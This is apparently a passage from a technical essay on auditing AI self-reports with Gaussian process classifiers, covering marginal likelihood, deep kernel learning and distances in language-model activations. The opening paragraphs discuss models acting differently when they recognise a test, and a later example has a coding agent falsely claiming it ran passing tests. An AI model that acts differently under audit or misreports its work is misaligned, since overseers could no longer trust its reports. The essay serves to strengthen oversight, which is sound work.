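Test cases may also differ from real ones because the AI system recognises them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

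An auditor of self-reports would need to know both. Suppose a coding agent describes its work more carefully when it suspects a test. Reports with a score of 0.95 might then be right 95% of the time in the audit but only 88% of the time in use. The audit's reliability table would look perfect. Conformal prediction would fail too, because its proof assumes that the new case could equally well have been one of the calibration cases. The risk is probably smaller for answers to factual questions, where the model may have little to change.

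The best protection is to draw the audit set at random from reports the system has already written in real use, so that it can't tell which ones somebody will check. The selection has to be random because reviewers who label only low-scoring reports learn nothing about the high-scoring ones. The auditor also has to repeat the audit, because users, tasks and models change, and last month's reports may not be exchangeable with next month's.

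## Choosing the kernel by marginal likelihood

By the time an auditor tests a classifier, the kernel has been chosen and the developer has frozen the classifier. A bad kernel choice can badly distort the scores. In an earlier example, a length scale three times too long produced a score of 0.78 when the chance of being right was 54%.

The argument's third premise is that the marginal likelihood is a sound way to choose the kernel, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's judgement. Calculating it requires no labels beyond those in the training set, and an auditor who has that set can repeat the calculation. How well the method works depends largely on how many settings the developer uses it to fit.

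### The probability of the training labels

For a kernel with settings $\theta$, the marginal likelihood is

$$p(y \mid \theta) = \int p(y \mid f)\,p(f \mid \theta)\,df,$$

the probability of the training labels averaged over every latent function that the prior allows. The usual procedure is to choose the settings that make it as large as possible.

Two labels are enough to show how it works. With the probit link, a report gets the label "right" if its latent value plus some standard Gaussian noise is positive. If these noisy latent values have correlation $\rho$ for two reports, the probability that both labels are "right" is

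$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

| Correlation | Both "right" | First "right", second "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The probabilities of the four possible patterns of two labels must add up to one, so a kernel that makes agreement more likely makes disagreement less likely. Two "right" labels are 1.7 times as probable under the correlated kernel as under the uncorrelated one, while labels that disagree are 3.5 times as probable under the uncorrelated kernel.

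Now suppose the training set has 20 such pairs, unrelated to each other, and the labels agree in 16 of them. These labels are 37 times as probable with a correlation of 0.9 as with no correlation. They are most probable at a correlation of 0.81, where the ratio is 47. At that correlation, the classifier predicts that 80% of pairs will agree, which matches the share in the training set. With one setting to choose and 20 pairs, the marginal likelihood leads to a sensible value.

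### Replaying the labels

By the ordinary rules of probability, the marginal likelihood is also a product of one-step-ahead predictions:

$$p(y \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, \theta).$$

In the two-label example, the first "right" has probability 0.5. With a correlation of 0.9, the second "right" then has probability 0.86, and the product is 0.43. An auditor can replay a whole training set in this way:

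1. Put the cases in any order and start the classifier with no labels.
2. Compute its score for the next case, then reveal the label.
3. Record the probability that the classifier gave to that label.
4. Add the case to the training set and repeat until no cases are left.
5. Multiply the recorded probabilities, or add their logarithms.

The product should be the same in every order. If it changes much, the approximation to the posterior is poor.

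The replay is a series of genuine forecasts only if the developer fixed the kernel before seeing the labels. If the developer tuned the kernel on all 300 labels, the forecast for the tenth label already uses information from the 290 after it. To avoid this, the auditor can refit the kernel at each step using only the labels revealed so far.

The auditor also has to know how the developer computed the marginal likelihood, because there is usually no exact formula for it in a classifier, and an approximation can favour some kernels without evidence. For example, if the prior mean is zero, a single "right" label has probability 0.5 under any kernel, so it contains no information about the prior variance. But the Laplace approximation with the logistic link gives 0.50 when the variance is 1, 0.47 when it is 25 and 0.44 when it is 100, so it favours a small variance.

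### Data fit and complexity

For regression with Gaussian noise, there is an exact formula. The Dirichlet method described earlier turns labels into measurements of this kind. If $C = K + \sigma_n^2 I$ is the kernel matrix plus the noise variance, then

$$\log p(y) = \underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{2}\,y^\top C^{-1} y}_{\text{data fit}} \;\underbrace{-\,\tfrac{1}{2}\log|C|}_{\text{complexity penalty}} \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

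The data fit is poor when the measurements vary in ways that the kernel makes unlikely. The complexity penalty depends on the determinant of $C$, which is large when the kernel allows many different data sets. Shortening the length scale lets the function bend more, so the fit improves and the penalty grows. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), the marginal likelihood is highest for a kernel just expressive enough to fit the data.

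For a classifier, the corresponding split is

$$\log p(y) = E\bigl[\log p(y \mid f)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(f \mid y)\,\|\,p(f)\bigr),$$

where the expectation is over the posterior. The penalty here is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. Replacing the exact posterior with an approximate one gives a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and software for large data sets maximises that bound instead.

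A cruder version of the same idea is the *Occam factor*, the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. The marginal likelihood is roughly the probability of the data at the best parameter value multiplied by this factor. If the prior allows a parameter a range of 10 units and the data narrow it to a range of 1, the factor is 0.1. With several parameters, the probability is multiplied by one such factor for each parameter that the data narrow down.

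*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with points on a straight line. A polynomial with 100 terms can fit them as well as a straight line through the origin, but it gives this data set much less probability because it could also have produced a huge variety of other curves. The paper also cites a calculation about the irregularities in Mercury's orbit, in which general relativity has a higher marginal likelihood than an undiscovered planet or orbital debris because those explanations could have accounted for many other orbits too.

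Using the marginal likelihood is also practical because the developer can train on every label, and software can compute how it changes with each setting and so adjust several at once. Lotfi and colleagues describe the marginal likelihood as the standard way to fit Gaussian process kernels and say it works much better than ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. In the lecture *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, Rasmussen (2022) tells students that Occam's razor is automatic and avoids overfitting.

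Fong and Holmes prove in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that comparing models by log marginal likelihood is equivalent to comparing them by an exhaustive form of cross-validation. This form holds out every possible subset of the data, scores the predictions by their log probability, and averages the scores over all the subsets and sizes.

### Judging the prior or the trained classifier

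This equivalence also points to a weakness of the marginal likelihood. With 300 labels, it gives predictions made after 10 labels the same weight as those made after 290, although people will only use the classifier trained on all 300.

Lotfi and colleagues' main objection is that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior. A developer choosing a classifier wants to know how well it will predict new cases after training, and a model can do badly by one measure and well by the other.

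Their simplest example is estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution, with a Gaussian prior on that mean. Once the prior is wide, making it ten times wider barely changes the predictions after training, because the data outweigh the prior. But the wider prior makes the training data about ten times less probable. Two models with nearly identical predictions can therefore have very different marginal likelihoods.

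In another example, the marginal likelihood is higher for the worse model. Lotfi and colleagues drew 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model containing all nine with one containing only three. The nine-frequency model fitted the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model. The data were therefore more than 60 billion times as probable under the three-frequency model.

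The one-step-ahead predictions explain why. The nine-frequency model predicted the early points badly, because its prior allowed large high-frequency waves that were not in the data. After about 50 points it predicted better than its rival, but the early losses kept its total lower until there were 297 points. Giving the high frequencies smaller prior variances made the model predict well throughout.

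Their proposed remedy is the *conditional marginal likelihood*, which leaves out the early predictions:

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, \theta).$$

The first $m-1$ labels only train the classifier, and the remaining ones test it. In the wave example, Lotfi and colleagues conditioned on 85 points and averaged over 200 random orders. The better model, with nine frequencies, now scored higher than the three-frequency model, at 28.9 compared with 11.45.

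An auditor can compute this from the same replay by adding only the later log probabilities. But with 300 labels and $m = 241$, the comparison rests on 60 predictions, so luck affects it more than it would with all 300. A developer who can choose $m$ after seeing the results also regains some of the discretion that the rule was supposed to remove.

The conditional version shares at least one fault with the original. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 data sets from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 4 and fitted the length scale to each. Both versions chose values that were too long on average, especially with fewer than 20 points. For self-reports, an overlong length scale makes the classifier treat unfamiliar cases as more familiar than they are. The bias disappeared with more data, so it matters most to an auditor with very few labels.

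Lotfi and colleagues also expect the conditional version to overfit when there are many settings to tune, because the settings are still fitted to the same labels used for scoring. Both versions keep only the best combination of settings and ignore uncertainty about them. This does little harm with two settings and plenty of labels, but it can do a lot of harm when the settings are the weights of a neural network.

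### When network weights become kernel settings

An ordinary kernel measures distance between inputs as they come. If the inputs are images or long activation vectors, the distances may have little to do with the labels. *Deep kernel learning* handles this by passing each input through a neural network $g$ with weights $\phi$ and applying an ordinary kernel to the output:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x, x') = k\bigl(g_\phi(x),\, g_\phi(x')\bigr).$$

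In deep kernel learning, a neural network's weights become kernel settings, and training adjusts all the settings to raise the marginal likelihood. When Wilson, Hu, Salakhutdinov and Xing introduced the name in 2016, they wrote that the marginal likelihood would calibrate the model's complexity automatically, without regularisation or cross-validation.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) tested that claim in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, beginning with a regression problem that has one input and 200 data points. Their network had hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and passed two numbers to a squared exponential kernel. It had about 5,350 weights, or 27 per data point.

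An ordinary Gaussian process gave a smooth curve that fitted the data well. The deep kernel gave a jagged curve that went wildly wrong outside the range of the data. The same network trained to minimise squared error, with no Gaussian process on top, overfitted less than the deep kernel. Training was also unstable. Different starting weights could produce very different curves, and five runs that varied them had sudden drops in the marginal likelihood and often ended with different values.

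To explain this, Ober and colleagues prove a result about the data-fit term. Suppose the kernel has an overall variance $\sigma_f^2$ that training can adjust, as nearly all kernels do. Write $C = \sigma_f^2\,\hat C$, where $\hat C$ contains the correlations and the noise relative to $\sigma_f^2$. Then

$$\log p(y) = -\frac{N}{2}\log\sigma_f^2 - \frac{1}{2}\log|\hat C| - \frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\,y^\top\hat C^{-1}y + \text{constant}.$$

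Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_f^2$ to zero gives

$$\sigma_f^2 = \frac{1}{N}\,y^\top\hat C^{-1}y.$$

Substituting this into the data-fit term gives exactly $-N/2$, whatever the kernel. With 200 points that is −100, and the data-fit curves in the experiment settled near −100. After training, any difference in marginal likelihood between two such kernels therefore comes from the complexity penalty.

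Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking $\sigma_f^2$ or $|\hat C|$. Ober and colleagues argue that $\sigma_f^2$ cannot shrink much without spoiling the fit. The determinant shrinks when the data points become more correlated, and training a network with thousands of weights can increase the correlation while barely affecting the fit. One way is *feature collapse*, in which the network maps different inputs to almost the same features.

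The correlations in the toy problem support this account. With the ordinary kernel, the correlation with a given point fell smoothly with distance, while the deep kernel kept it close to one across the whole range of inputs. Runs with less correlation also ended with a lower marginal likelihood.

If the classifier treats every case as closely related to the training data, its latent variance will be small even for cases unlike any in that data. The proposed check on self-reports will then lose the warning that the auditor relies on.

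The same freedom can mislead a classifier. Suppose the labels on 100 reports are coin flips, 50 "right" and 50 "wrong", so there is nothing to learn. A kernel that treats the reports as unrelated gives these labels a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Now suppose a flexible network memorises the labels by sending the 50 "right" reports to one point and the 50 "wrong" ones to a distant point. With the probit link and a prior variance of 25, the same labels now have a probability of about 0.11.

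The marginal likelihood has risen by a factor of about $10^{29}$, and the classifier would fit the training labels very well. But it would give a score above 0.99 to any new report that the network maps to the "right" point, even though such reports would be correct half the time.

### Better objective, worse predictions

Ober and colleagues then turned to real data. On a small data set of Boston house prices, the marginal likelihood (or the lower bound that stands in for it) ranked three models in exactly the wrong order:

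| Model | Objective per training case | Test log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel | −1.66 | −0.33 |
| Deep kernel, trained on small batches | 0.47 | −1.12 |
| Deep kernel, trained on all the data at once | 2.47 | −67.55 |

The *test log likelihood* is the average log probability (for measurements, the log probability density) of the true values in held-out cases, so higher is better. A figure like −67.55 means the model was very confident and often badly wrong. The result did not hold for all five regression data sets. On one of the others, the deep kernel with the highest objective also gave the best predictions.

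Training on small random batches adds noise to every step, which keeps the network from maximising the objective too precisely and so protects it from overfitting. Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernels owe their good results mainly to this accidental protection. *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026) still treats overfitting as a risk and recommends small batches and extra regularisation.

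If this explanation is right, larger batches should improve the objective but make the predictions worse. Ober and colleagues tested this on UTKFace, a set of about 24,000 photographs of faces used to predict each person's age, and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each dataset, they trained a standard image network, then either froze it and fitted only the Gaussian process on its ten output features, or continued training the network together with the Gaussian process. They raised the batch size from 100 to 200 for UTKFace and from 100 to 500 for CIFAR-10.

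| Images | Network | Objective, small → large batch | Test log likelihood, small → large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Trained further | 1.03 → 1.43 | −4.74 → −10.43 |
| UTKFace | Frozen | 1.05 → 0.75 | −7.55 → −5.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained further | 0.00 → 0.00 | −1.13 → −1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen | −0.02 → −0.02 | −1.14 → −1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, with cropped and flipped copies | Trained further | −0.03 → −0.01 | −0.64 → −0.84 |
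| CIFAR-10, with cropped and flipped copies | Frozen | −0.07 → −0.06 | −0.68 → −0.67 |

On the faces, further training of the network improved the objective but sharply lowered the test log likelihood. The typical error in predicted age shrank, so the drop came from the stated uncertainty. On the original CIFAR-10 images, the objective was already so close to its ceiling of zero that any gain would not show at two decimal places. With cropped and flipped copies added, the objective rose slightly and the test log likelihood clearly fell, as with the faces.

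The CIFAR-10 result is more relevant to self-reports because CIFAR-10 is a classification task. Accuracy stayed at 79% on the original images, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the problem. But on the images that the classifier got wrong, the typical probability it gave to the correct class fell from about 0.5% to 0.1%, so it became more confident in its mistakes.

Freezing the network prevented most of this harm. With large batches, the frozen version had a better test log likelihood in all three comparisons, despite a lower objective. The evidence is weaker for the faces, where the frozen version's three runs varied widely (standard error 4.78). For CIFAR-10, the standard errors were 0.01 or less.

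In a smaller experiment on 5,000 handwritten digits, the frozen version also had the best test accuracy, by a small margin, even though its loss was the highest of the three models tested. The deep kernel reached a low loss but overfitted significantly.

However, the frozen version's probabilities were still not well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.13 to 0.14 on the original CIFAR-10 images. The network had already learned to classify its training images almost perfectly, so its features probably separated those images better than new ones. A language model that has never trained on the correctness labels would not have this problem.

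### Averaging over the weights

Ober and colleagues also tried a more thorough remedy, a fully Bayesian method. It gives the weights a prior and averages the predictions over many sets of weights drawn from their posterior, instead of keeping only the best set. Sets that fit the training data equally well can disagree about a new case, and the average reflects that disagreement.

On the toy problem, they sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but slow. The jagged curve disappeared, and the uncertainty grew outside the range of the data, as it should. The method also avoided overfitting on a smaller sample of the same data.

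That method was too slow for the images, so they used a faster one that adds noise to ordinary training steps and saves the weights at intervals. For the faces, the test log likelihood rose to 0.42, compared with −4.74 for the best earlier deep kernel. On CIFAR-10, it rose only from −1.13 to −1.11, while calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.13 and accuracy dropped slightly.

Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, draws the general lesson that it is better to be as fully Bayesian as possible. But this makes more work for an auditor. The image experiments averaged over 50 saved sets of weights, so anyone recomputing a score needs all 50 and must run each one. The auditor also has to judge whether the sampling was good enough, which is harder than checking a calculation with two kernel settings.

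### The dispute over the explanation

The four researchers who named deep kernel learning published an answer four years later. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, accept the algebra but reject the conclusion that the complexity penalty takes over. They point out that the best $\sigma_f^2$ depends on the data and on every other kernel setting. Putting its formula back into the penalty gives

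$$\frac{N}{2}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\,y^\top\hat C^{-1}y\right) + \frac{1}{2}\log|\hat C|.$$

The expression inside the large brackets measures how well the correlations fit the data. The penalty therefore now includes data fit, which training still has to balance against the determinant.

They add that if increasing the correlations always improved the training objective, training would also produce enormous length scales for ordinary kernels. Standard Gaussian process fits would then look almost like straight lines, but in practice they don't.

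Two measurements show that the point is correct. Let the correlation between them be 0 or 0.9, and choose $\sigma_f^2$ to maximise the marginal likelihood each time:

| Measurements | Correlation | Best $\sigma_f^2$ | Data-fit term | Complexity penalty | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.82 | −1 | −0.20 | −2.64 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.53 | −1 | −1.47 | −1.37 |
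| 1 and −0.8 | 0 | 0.82 | −1 | −0.20 | −2.64 |
| 1 and −0.8 | 0.9 | 8.11 | −1 | 1.26 | −4.10 |

The data-fit term is −1 in every row, as Ober and colleagues proved. But the penalty falls as correlation increases only when the measurements are similar. When they differ, correlating them requires a much larger $\sigma_f^2$, and the marginal likelihood drops. The data therefore still affect training even though the data-fit term is constant.

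This explains why ordinary kernels are fairly safe, but the explanation doesn't extend to deep ones. An ordinary kernel with one length scale can't correlate the first pair of measurements without also correlating any other pair that is equally close together. A network can move the inputs so that cases with similar labels are close together, however else they differ, as the coin-flip classifier does. Both parts of the expression then fall at once.

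Ober and colleagues had already limited their claim to kernels flexible enough to adjust the correlations with little effect on the fit. Their proof also contains the formula for $\sigma_f^2$ that Wilson and colleagues restored. The reply corrects the impression that only the determinant matters, but it does not refute the mechanism for flexible kernels.

Wilson and colleagues also report no new experiments on the toy problem, the house prices or the images, so they don't refute the measurements made on them. They cite many successful applications, say that training on all the data at once regularly works well, and note that the variational autoencoder, another kind of model, uses a bound on the marginal likelihood to train millions of weights. These successes are good evidence that deep kernels can work, but they don't show that a higher marginal likelihood means better calibrated probabilities,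 which the third premise requires.

The disagreement is smaller in practice than in theory. Wilson and colleagues grant that the marginal likelihood may not match performance on new cases, for example because of overfitting. Their suggestions include using the conditional marginal likelihood, a fully Bayesian treatment, and training the network first and then freezing it. Lotfi and colleagues, who include Wilson, found that the conditional version improved deep kernels when training data were scarce, but helped less as the data grew.

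### How many settings the labels chose

A squared exponential kernel on frozen activations has two settings, the variance and the length scale, so choosing one is very different from choosing a deep kernel with 5,350 weights.

If the developer fixes one kernel before anyone sees the labels, there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the labels will be at least 1,000 times as probable under this kernel as under the process that produced them. This is because the ratio of the two probabilities averages at most one over all the labels that could have occurred. For a list of kernels, the chance that at least one reaches a given ratio is at most the sum of the individual chances. With the grid of 256 settings that Nickisch and Rasmussen used, there is at most a 1% chance that any setting makes the labels at least 25,600 times as probable as the true process does.

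A wrong kernel from a short list can therefore gain only a limited amount by luck. The memorising network in the coin-flip example beat the true process by a factor of $10^{29}$ only because training used the labels to select its kernel from an enormous range of possibilities. Lotfi and colleagues describe a similar effect in bounds on test error. Comparing $k$ models fixed in advance adds only $\log k$ to the penalty in the bound, but tuning continuous settings on the data removes the guarantee.

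So the auditor should ask the developer for a list of every setting fitted to the labels, along with the values considered. The name of the kernel is not enough, because a common version of the squared exponential kernel has a separate length scale for each entry of the input vector. On activation vectors with 4,096 entries, that kernel has more than 4,000 settings, which could easily exceed the number of labelled reports. The list should also include the choice of which network layer to read, if the developer made it by comparing results on the same labels.

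A developer with few labels for one task may still be able to learn useful features from other tasks. Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*, trained a network across 4,938 tasks, each about whether molecules act on a particular protein. For each of 157 new tasks, they kept the network fixed and used the marginal likelihood to choose only the few ordinary kernel settings. With 16 to 256 labelled molecules per task, this classified molecules better than every other method they tested, including deep kernel learning on each task separately. Part of the advantage came from the extra data, but the same approach would suit self-reports too, if a developer had labels from many kinds of task.

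The third premise therefore holds reasonably well when the developer fits a few settings to a few hundred labels and the representation stays frozen. It fails as a general rule for deep kernels, where a better marginal likelihood can come with worse probabilities. Even in the first case, the method only finds the best kernel among the candidates. With two settings, it can do almost nothing to correct a representation that puts dissimilar cases close together.

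## Whether distance in a large representation means anything

The argument's fourth premise is that reports with distant representations differ in ways that matter, so the latent variance rises when a report is unlike the labelled ones. This premise can fail if nearly all pairs of reports are equally far apart, or if the network gives a true report and a false one almost the same vector.

### Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions

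Many language models with about seven billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 numbers. Suppose first that these numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Corresponding entries of two vectors then differ by a normal amount with variance 2, and the square of that difference has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding up 4,096 of these squares gives

$$E[r^2] = 2 \times 4096 = 8192, \qquad \text{sd}(r^2) = \sqrt{8 \times 4096} \approx 181.$$

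About 95% of pairs are between 88.5 and 92.5 apart. In two dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distance would equal its mean, so some pairs would be close together and others far apart.

A squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 1 gives a typical pair of reports a correlation of $e^{-4096}$, which is effectively zero, so the classifier learns nothing it can apply to a new report. With a squared length scale of 4,096, the typical correlation is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and about 95% of pairs are between 0.35 and 0.38. Every report is then moderately correlated with every other, but none has close neighbours.

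If all the correlations were exactly 0.37, the latent value of each report would be the sum of a part shared by all reports and a part specific to that report. With a prior variance of 25, the shared part would have a variance of 9.2 and the specific part 15.8. Labels on other reports give no information about the specific part, so the latent variance of a new report could not fall below 15.8. With unlimited labels, every new report would get the overall success rate as its score, as in the constant 80% forecast in the opening section.

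In practice the correlations differ slightly, and a classifier can use those differences. Suppose right and wrong reports are four standard deviations apart along one direction and otherwise alike. This raises the average squared distance between a right and a wrong report by 16, from 8,192 to 8,208, while the standard deviation of that squared distance is 181. Using distance to tell these mixed pairs from pairs of the same kind would give an AUROC of only 0.525.

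But with 250 labelled reports of each kind, we could subtract the average vector of the wrong reports from that of the right ones and rank new reports along the resulting direction, with an AUROC of about 0.95. A Gaussian process with a linear kernel, or with a long length scale, can do much the same. So a classifier can rank reports well even when no report has a near neighbour. The same labelled reports do much less to lower the latent variance, because good ranking needs only one well-estimated direction, while low variance under a distance kernel needs labelled reports that are close in every direction.

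### Real activations

Real activations are less extreme because their entries are correlated and some directions vary much more than others. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, a common measure of *effective dimension* is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

For normally distributed vectors, the standard deviation of the squared distance is $\sqrt{2/d_{\text{eff}}}$ times its mean, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension. The ratio is 2% for 4,096 directions with equal variance. If one direction has a variance of 1,000 and the other 4,095 have a variance of 1, the effective dimension is only 26 and the ratio rises to 28%.

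Distances now vary a lot, but this doesn't make them more meaningful. In the example, the dominant direction accounts for a fifth of the average squared distance but more than 99% of its variation from pair to pair. Whether two reports count as close therefore depends almost entirely on that direction, which may have nothing to do with whether a report is true.

Measurements on language models suggest that distance in a large representation can be misleading. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors of randomly chosen words in GPT-2. Their cosine similarity averaged about 0.6 in most of the middle layers and almost 1 in the last layer, whereas independent random vectors would average 0. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three entries of a vector often dominate both cosine similarity and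 Euclidean distance. These entries were often not the ones that mattered to the model's behaviour.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than others and stay nearly constant whatever the input. Such activations could badly distort the token averages that some probes use. Suppose one entry is always 2,000 at the first token and near zero afterwards. Its average is 20 in a report of 100 tokens and 10 in a report of 200, which adds 100 to the squared distance between the reports. If the other 4,095 entries typically differ by 0.1, together they add only 41, so the kernel would mostly measure the difference in the reports' lengths.

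A simple repair is to subtract each entry's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which Timkey and van Schijndel found can correct for dominant entries. The *Mahalanobis distance* goes further by also removing correlations between entries. The squared distance from a vector $h$ to a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ is

$$(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu).$$

A developer can estimate the covariance from unlabelled activations, although for activations with 4,096 entries it contains 8.4 million separate numbers. However, rescaling every direction to the same variance also makes distances concentrate again. In the example with one dominant direction, this rescaling would raise the effective dimension from 26 to 4,096.

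Ficsor and Berend (2025), in *SUE*, object that the Mahalanobis distance assumes a particular mean and covariance structure for each class. They instead describe each vector as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary, then use labelled cases to find which patterns tend to accompany errors. On fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa text classifiers, this method generally matched or outperformed the others they tried, including Mahalanobis distance. It finds relevant differences more directly, but it uses correctness labels to decide which differences are relevant. For some data sets, they set aside 8,000 labelled cases for this, far more than most auditors of self-reports will have.

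Keeping only the main principal components requires no labels and can reduce thousands of dimensions to a few dozen. But it keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and the difference between true and false reports may lie in one it discards.

### Length scales that grow with dimension

Typical distances between vectors with independent entries grow with the square root of the dimension, so the length scale should grow too. Even an automatic search can fail if its starting value doesn't grow with the dimension. If the search starts at a length scale of 1 in the 4,096-dimensional example, the computer rounds every correlation to zero. Small changes to the length scale then leave the marginal likelihood unchanged, so the search has no basis for choosing a larger or smaller value.

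*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) addresses this in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to decide which input to try next. It puts a log-normal prior on the length scale, with a median of about $4.1\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ input dimensions. With this prior, a standard Gaussian process outperformed algorithms designed for high-dimensional problems on several real tasks.

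For 4,096 inputs between 0 and 1, the prior's median length scale is 263, about ten times the distance between two random points. The prior therefore favours functions that change slowly, but still allows shorter length scales if the data support them. It could suit a classifier of self-reports with few labels, because the developer can fix it before seeing any of them. However, it only makes the average pair of points related and doesn't show which directions matter.

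### Far from the labelled cases

Even with a good length scale, the form of the kernel determines the score and latent variance for reports far from the training data. The table uses the earlier training set of one case labelled "right", with a prior variance of 25 at that case. Each cell gives the score, with the latent variance in brackets. The linear kernel has no constant term, and the squared exponential kernel has a length scale much shorter than the vector.

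| New vector | Squared exponential | Linear | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the training case | 0.84 (10.9) | 0.84 (10.9) | 0.84 (10.9) |
| Same direction, ten times as long | 0.50 (25) | 0.86 (1,090) | 0.84 (10.9) |
| Same length, at right angles | 0.50 (25) | 0.50 (25) | 0.50 (25) |
| Same length, opposite direction | 0.50 (25) | 0.16 (10.9) | 0.16 (10.9) |

Only the squared exponential kernel returns to the prior in every distant case. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give a worst-case argument for this behaviour. If an adversary can choose the label after seeing the score $p$, the Brier penalty is the larger of $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$, and this maximum is smallest at $p = 0.5$. They note that the rule is conservative. If 90% of unfamiliar reports are right, a score of 0.5 has an average penalty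 of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a score of 0.9.

With a linear kernel, the score becomes more extreme far from the data, as described earlier, but only up to a limit. Suppose the latent mean and standard deviation are $a\delta$ and $b\delta$ at a distance $\delta$ along some direction. The approximate score from the earlier formula is then

$$s\!\left(\frac{a\delta}{\sqrt{1 + \pi b^2\delta^2/8}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; s\!\left(\frac{a}{b}\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}}\right) \quad \text{as } \delta \to \infty.$$

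If the mean is twice the standard deviation, the score levels off at 0.96. The exact average levels off at 0.977, the probability that the latent value is positive. An ordinary linear probe has no variance term, so its confidence approaches 1. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because the logit still grows without limit after it is divided by a constant.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a version of this result for networks built from linear pieces. They kept the network fixed and put a Gaussian distribution on the weights of its last layer. As the input grows along any direction, the confidence has a limit no higher than

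$$s\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the last-layer weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance.

This limit is below 1 but not necessarily low. If $\mu$ has length 3 and $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.1, the theorem allows a confidence above 0.9999. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a wider prior reduces confidence far from the data, but it also makes the classifier less confident about familiar cases.

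The cosine kernel ignores vector length. This may be reasonable for language models, because most of them rescale the vector before each layer uses it. But if a fault shows up as an unusually long vector, neither the score nor the variance will change. The high average similarities in GPT-2 are also a problem, because a kernel that gives almost every pair a correlation near 1 will make nearly every report look familiar. Subtracting the average vector first reduces this effect.

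### When the network does not separate the cases

Feature collapse causes the opposite problem, in which different cases end up too close together. A network has no reason to preserve a distinction that doesn't help with the task it learned. If it gives two reports the same vector $h$, then for any kernel and any labelled case $h_i$,

$$k(h(x), h_i) = k(h(x'), h_i).$$

The latent mean and variance depend on the new report only through these values and $k(h, h)$, so both reports get the same mean, variance and score. Changing the length scale or the kernel can't separate them, and neither can any other classifier that receives only these vectors.

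Suppose two coding agents each write "I ran the tests and they passed", but only one of them did. A network whose only input is that sentence must give both reports the same vector. If the training set has 50 true reports at that point and no false ones, a Gaussian process classifier with a prior variance of 25 gives a score above 0.99, and the latent variance falls to about 6. The false report gets the same score and variance as the true one, so neither number signals a problem. More labels would only correct the average. If 10% of such reports are false, the score should settle at 0.90 for all of them, which is calibrated but doesn't show which reports are false.

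In principle, a very short length scale can separate two vectors that are close but not identical. Suppose a true and a false report are 0.01 apart, while other reports are about 1 apart. A length scale of 0.005 reduces the correlation between the close pair to 0.14, but it also makes every other pair unrelated, so the classifier cannot generalise. A linear kernel could still use the difference between the true and false reports if that difference has the same direction in many pairs.

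Better inputs are the real solution. Activations from an agent with its command history in context, or a record of whether the test command appears in the log, may distinguish the two reports where the sentence alone can't.

### Spectral normalisation

The best-known attempt to prevent feature collapse is the *spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process*, or SNGP, which Liu and colleagues developed. It replaces a network's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process and limits how much the earlier layers can distort distances. The aim is a representation $h$ that satisfies

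$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x'),$$

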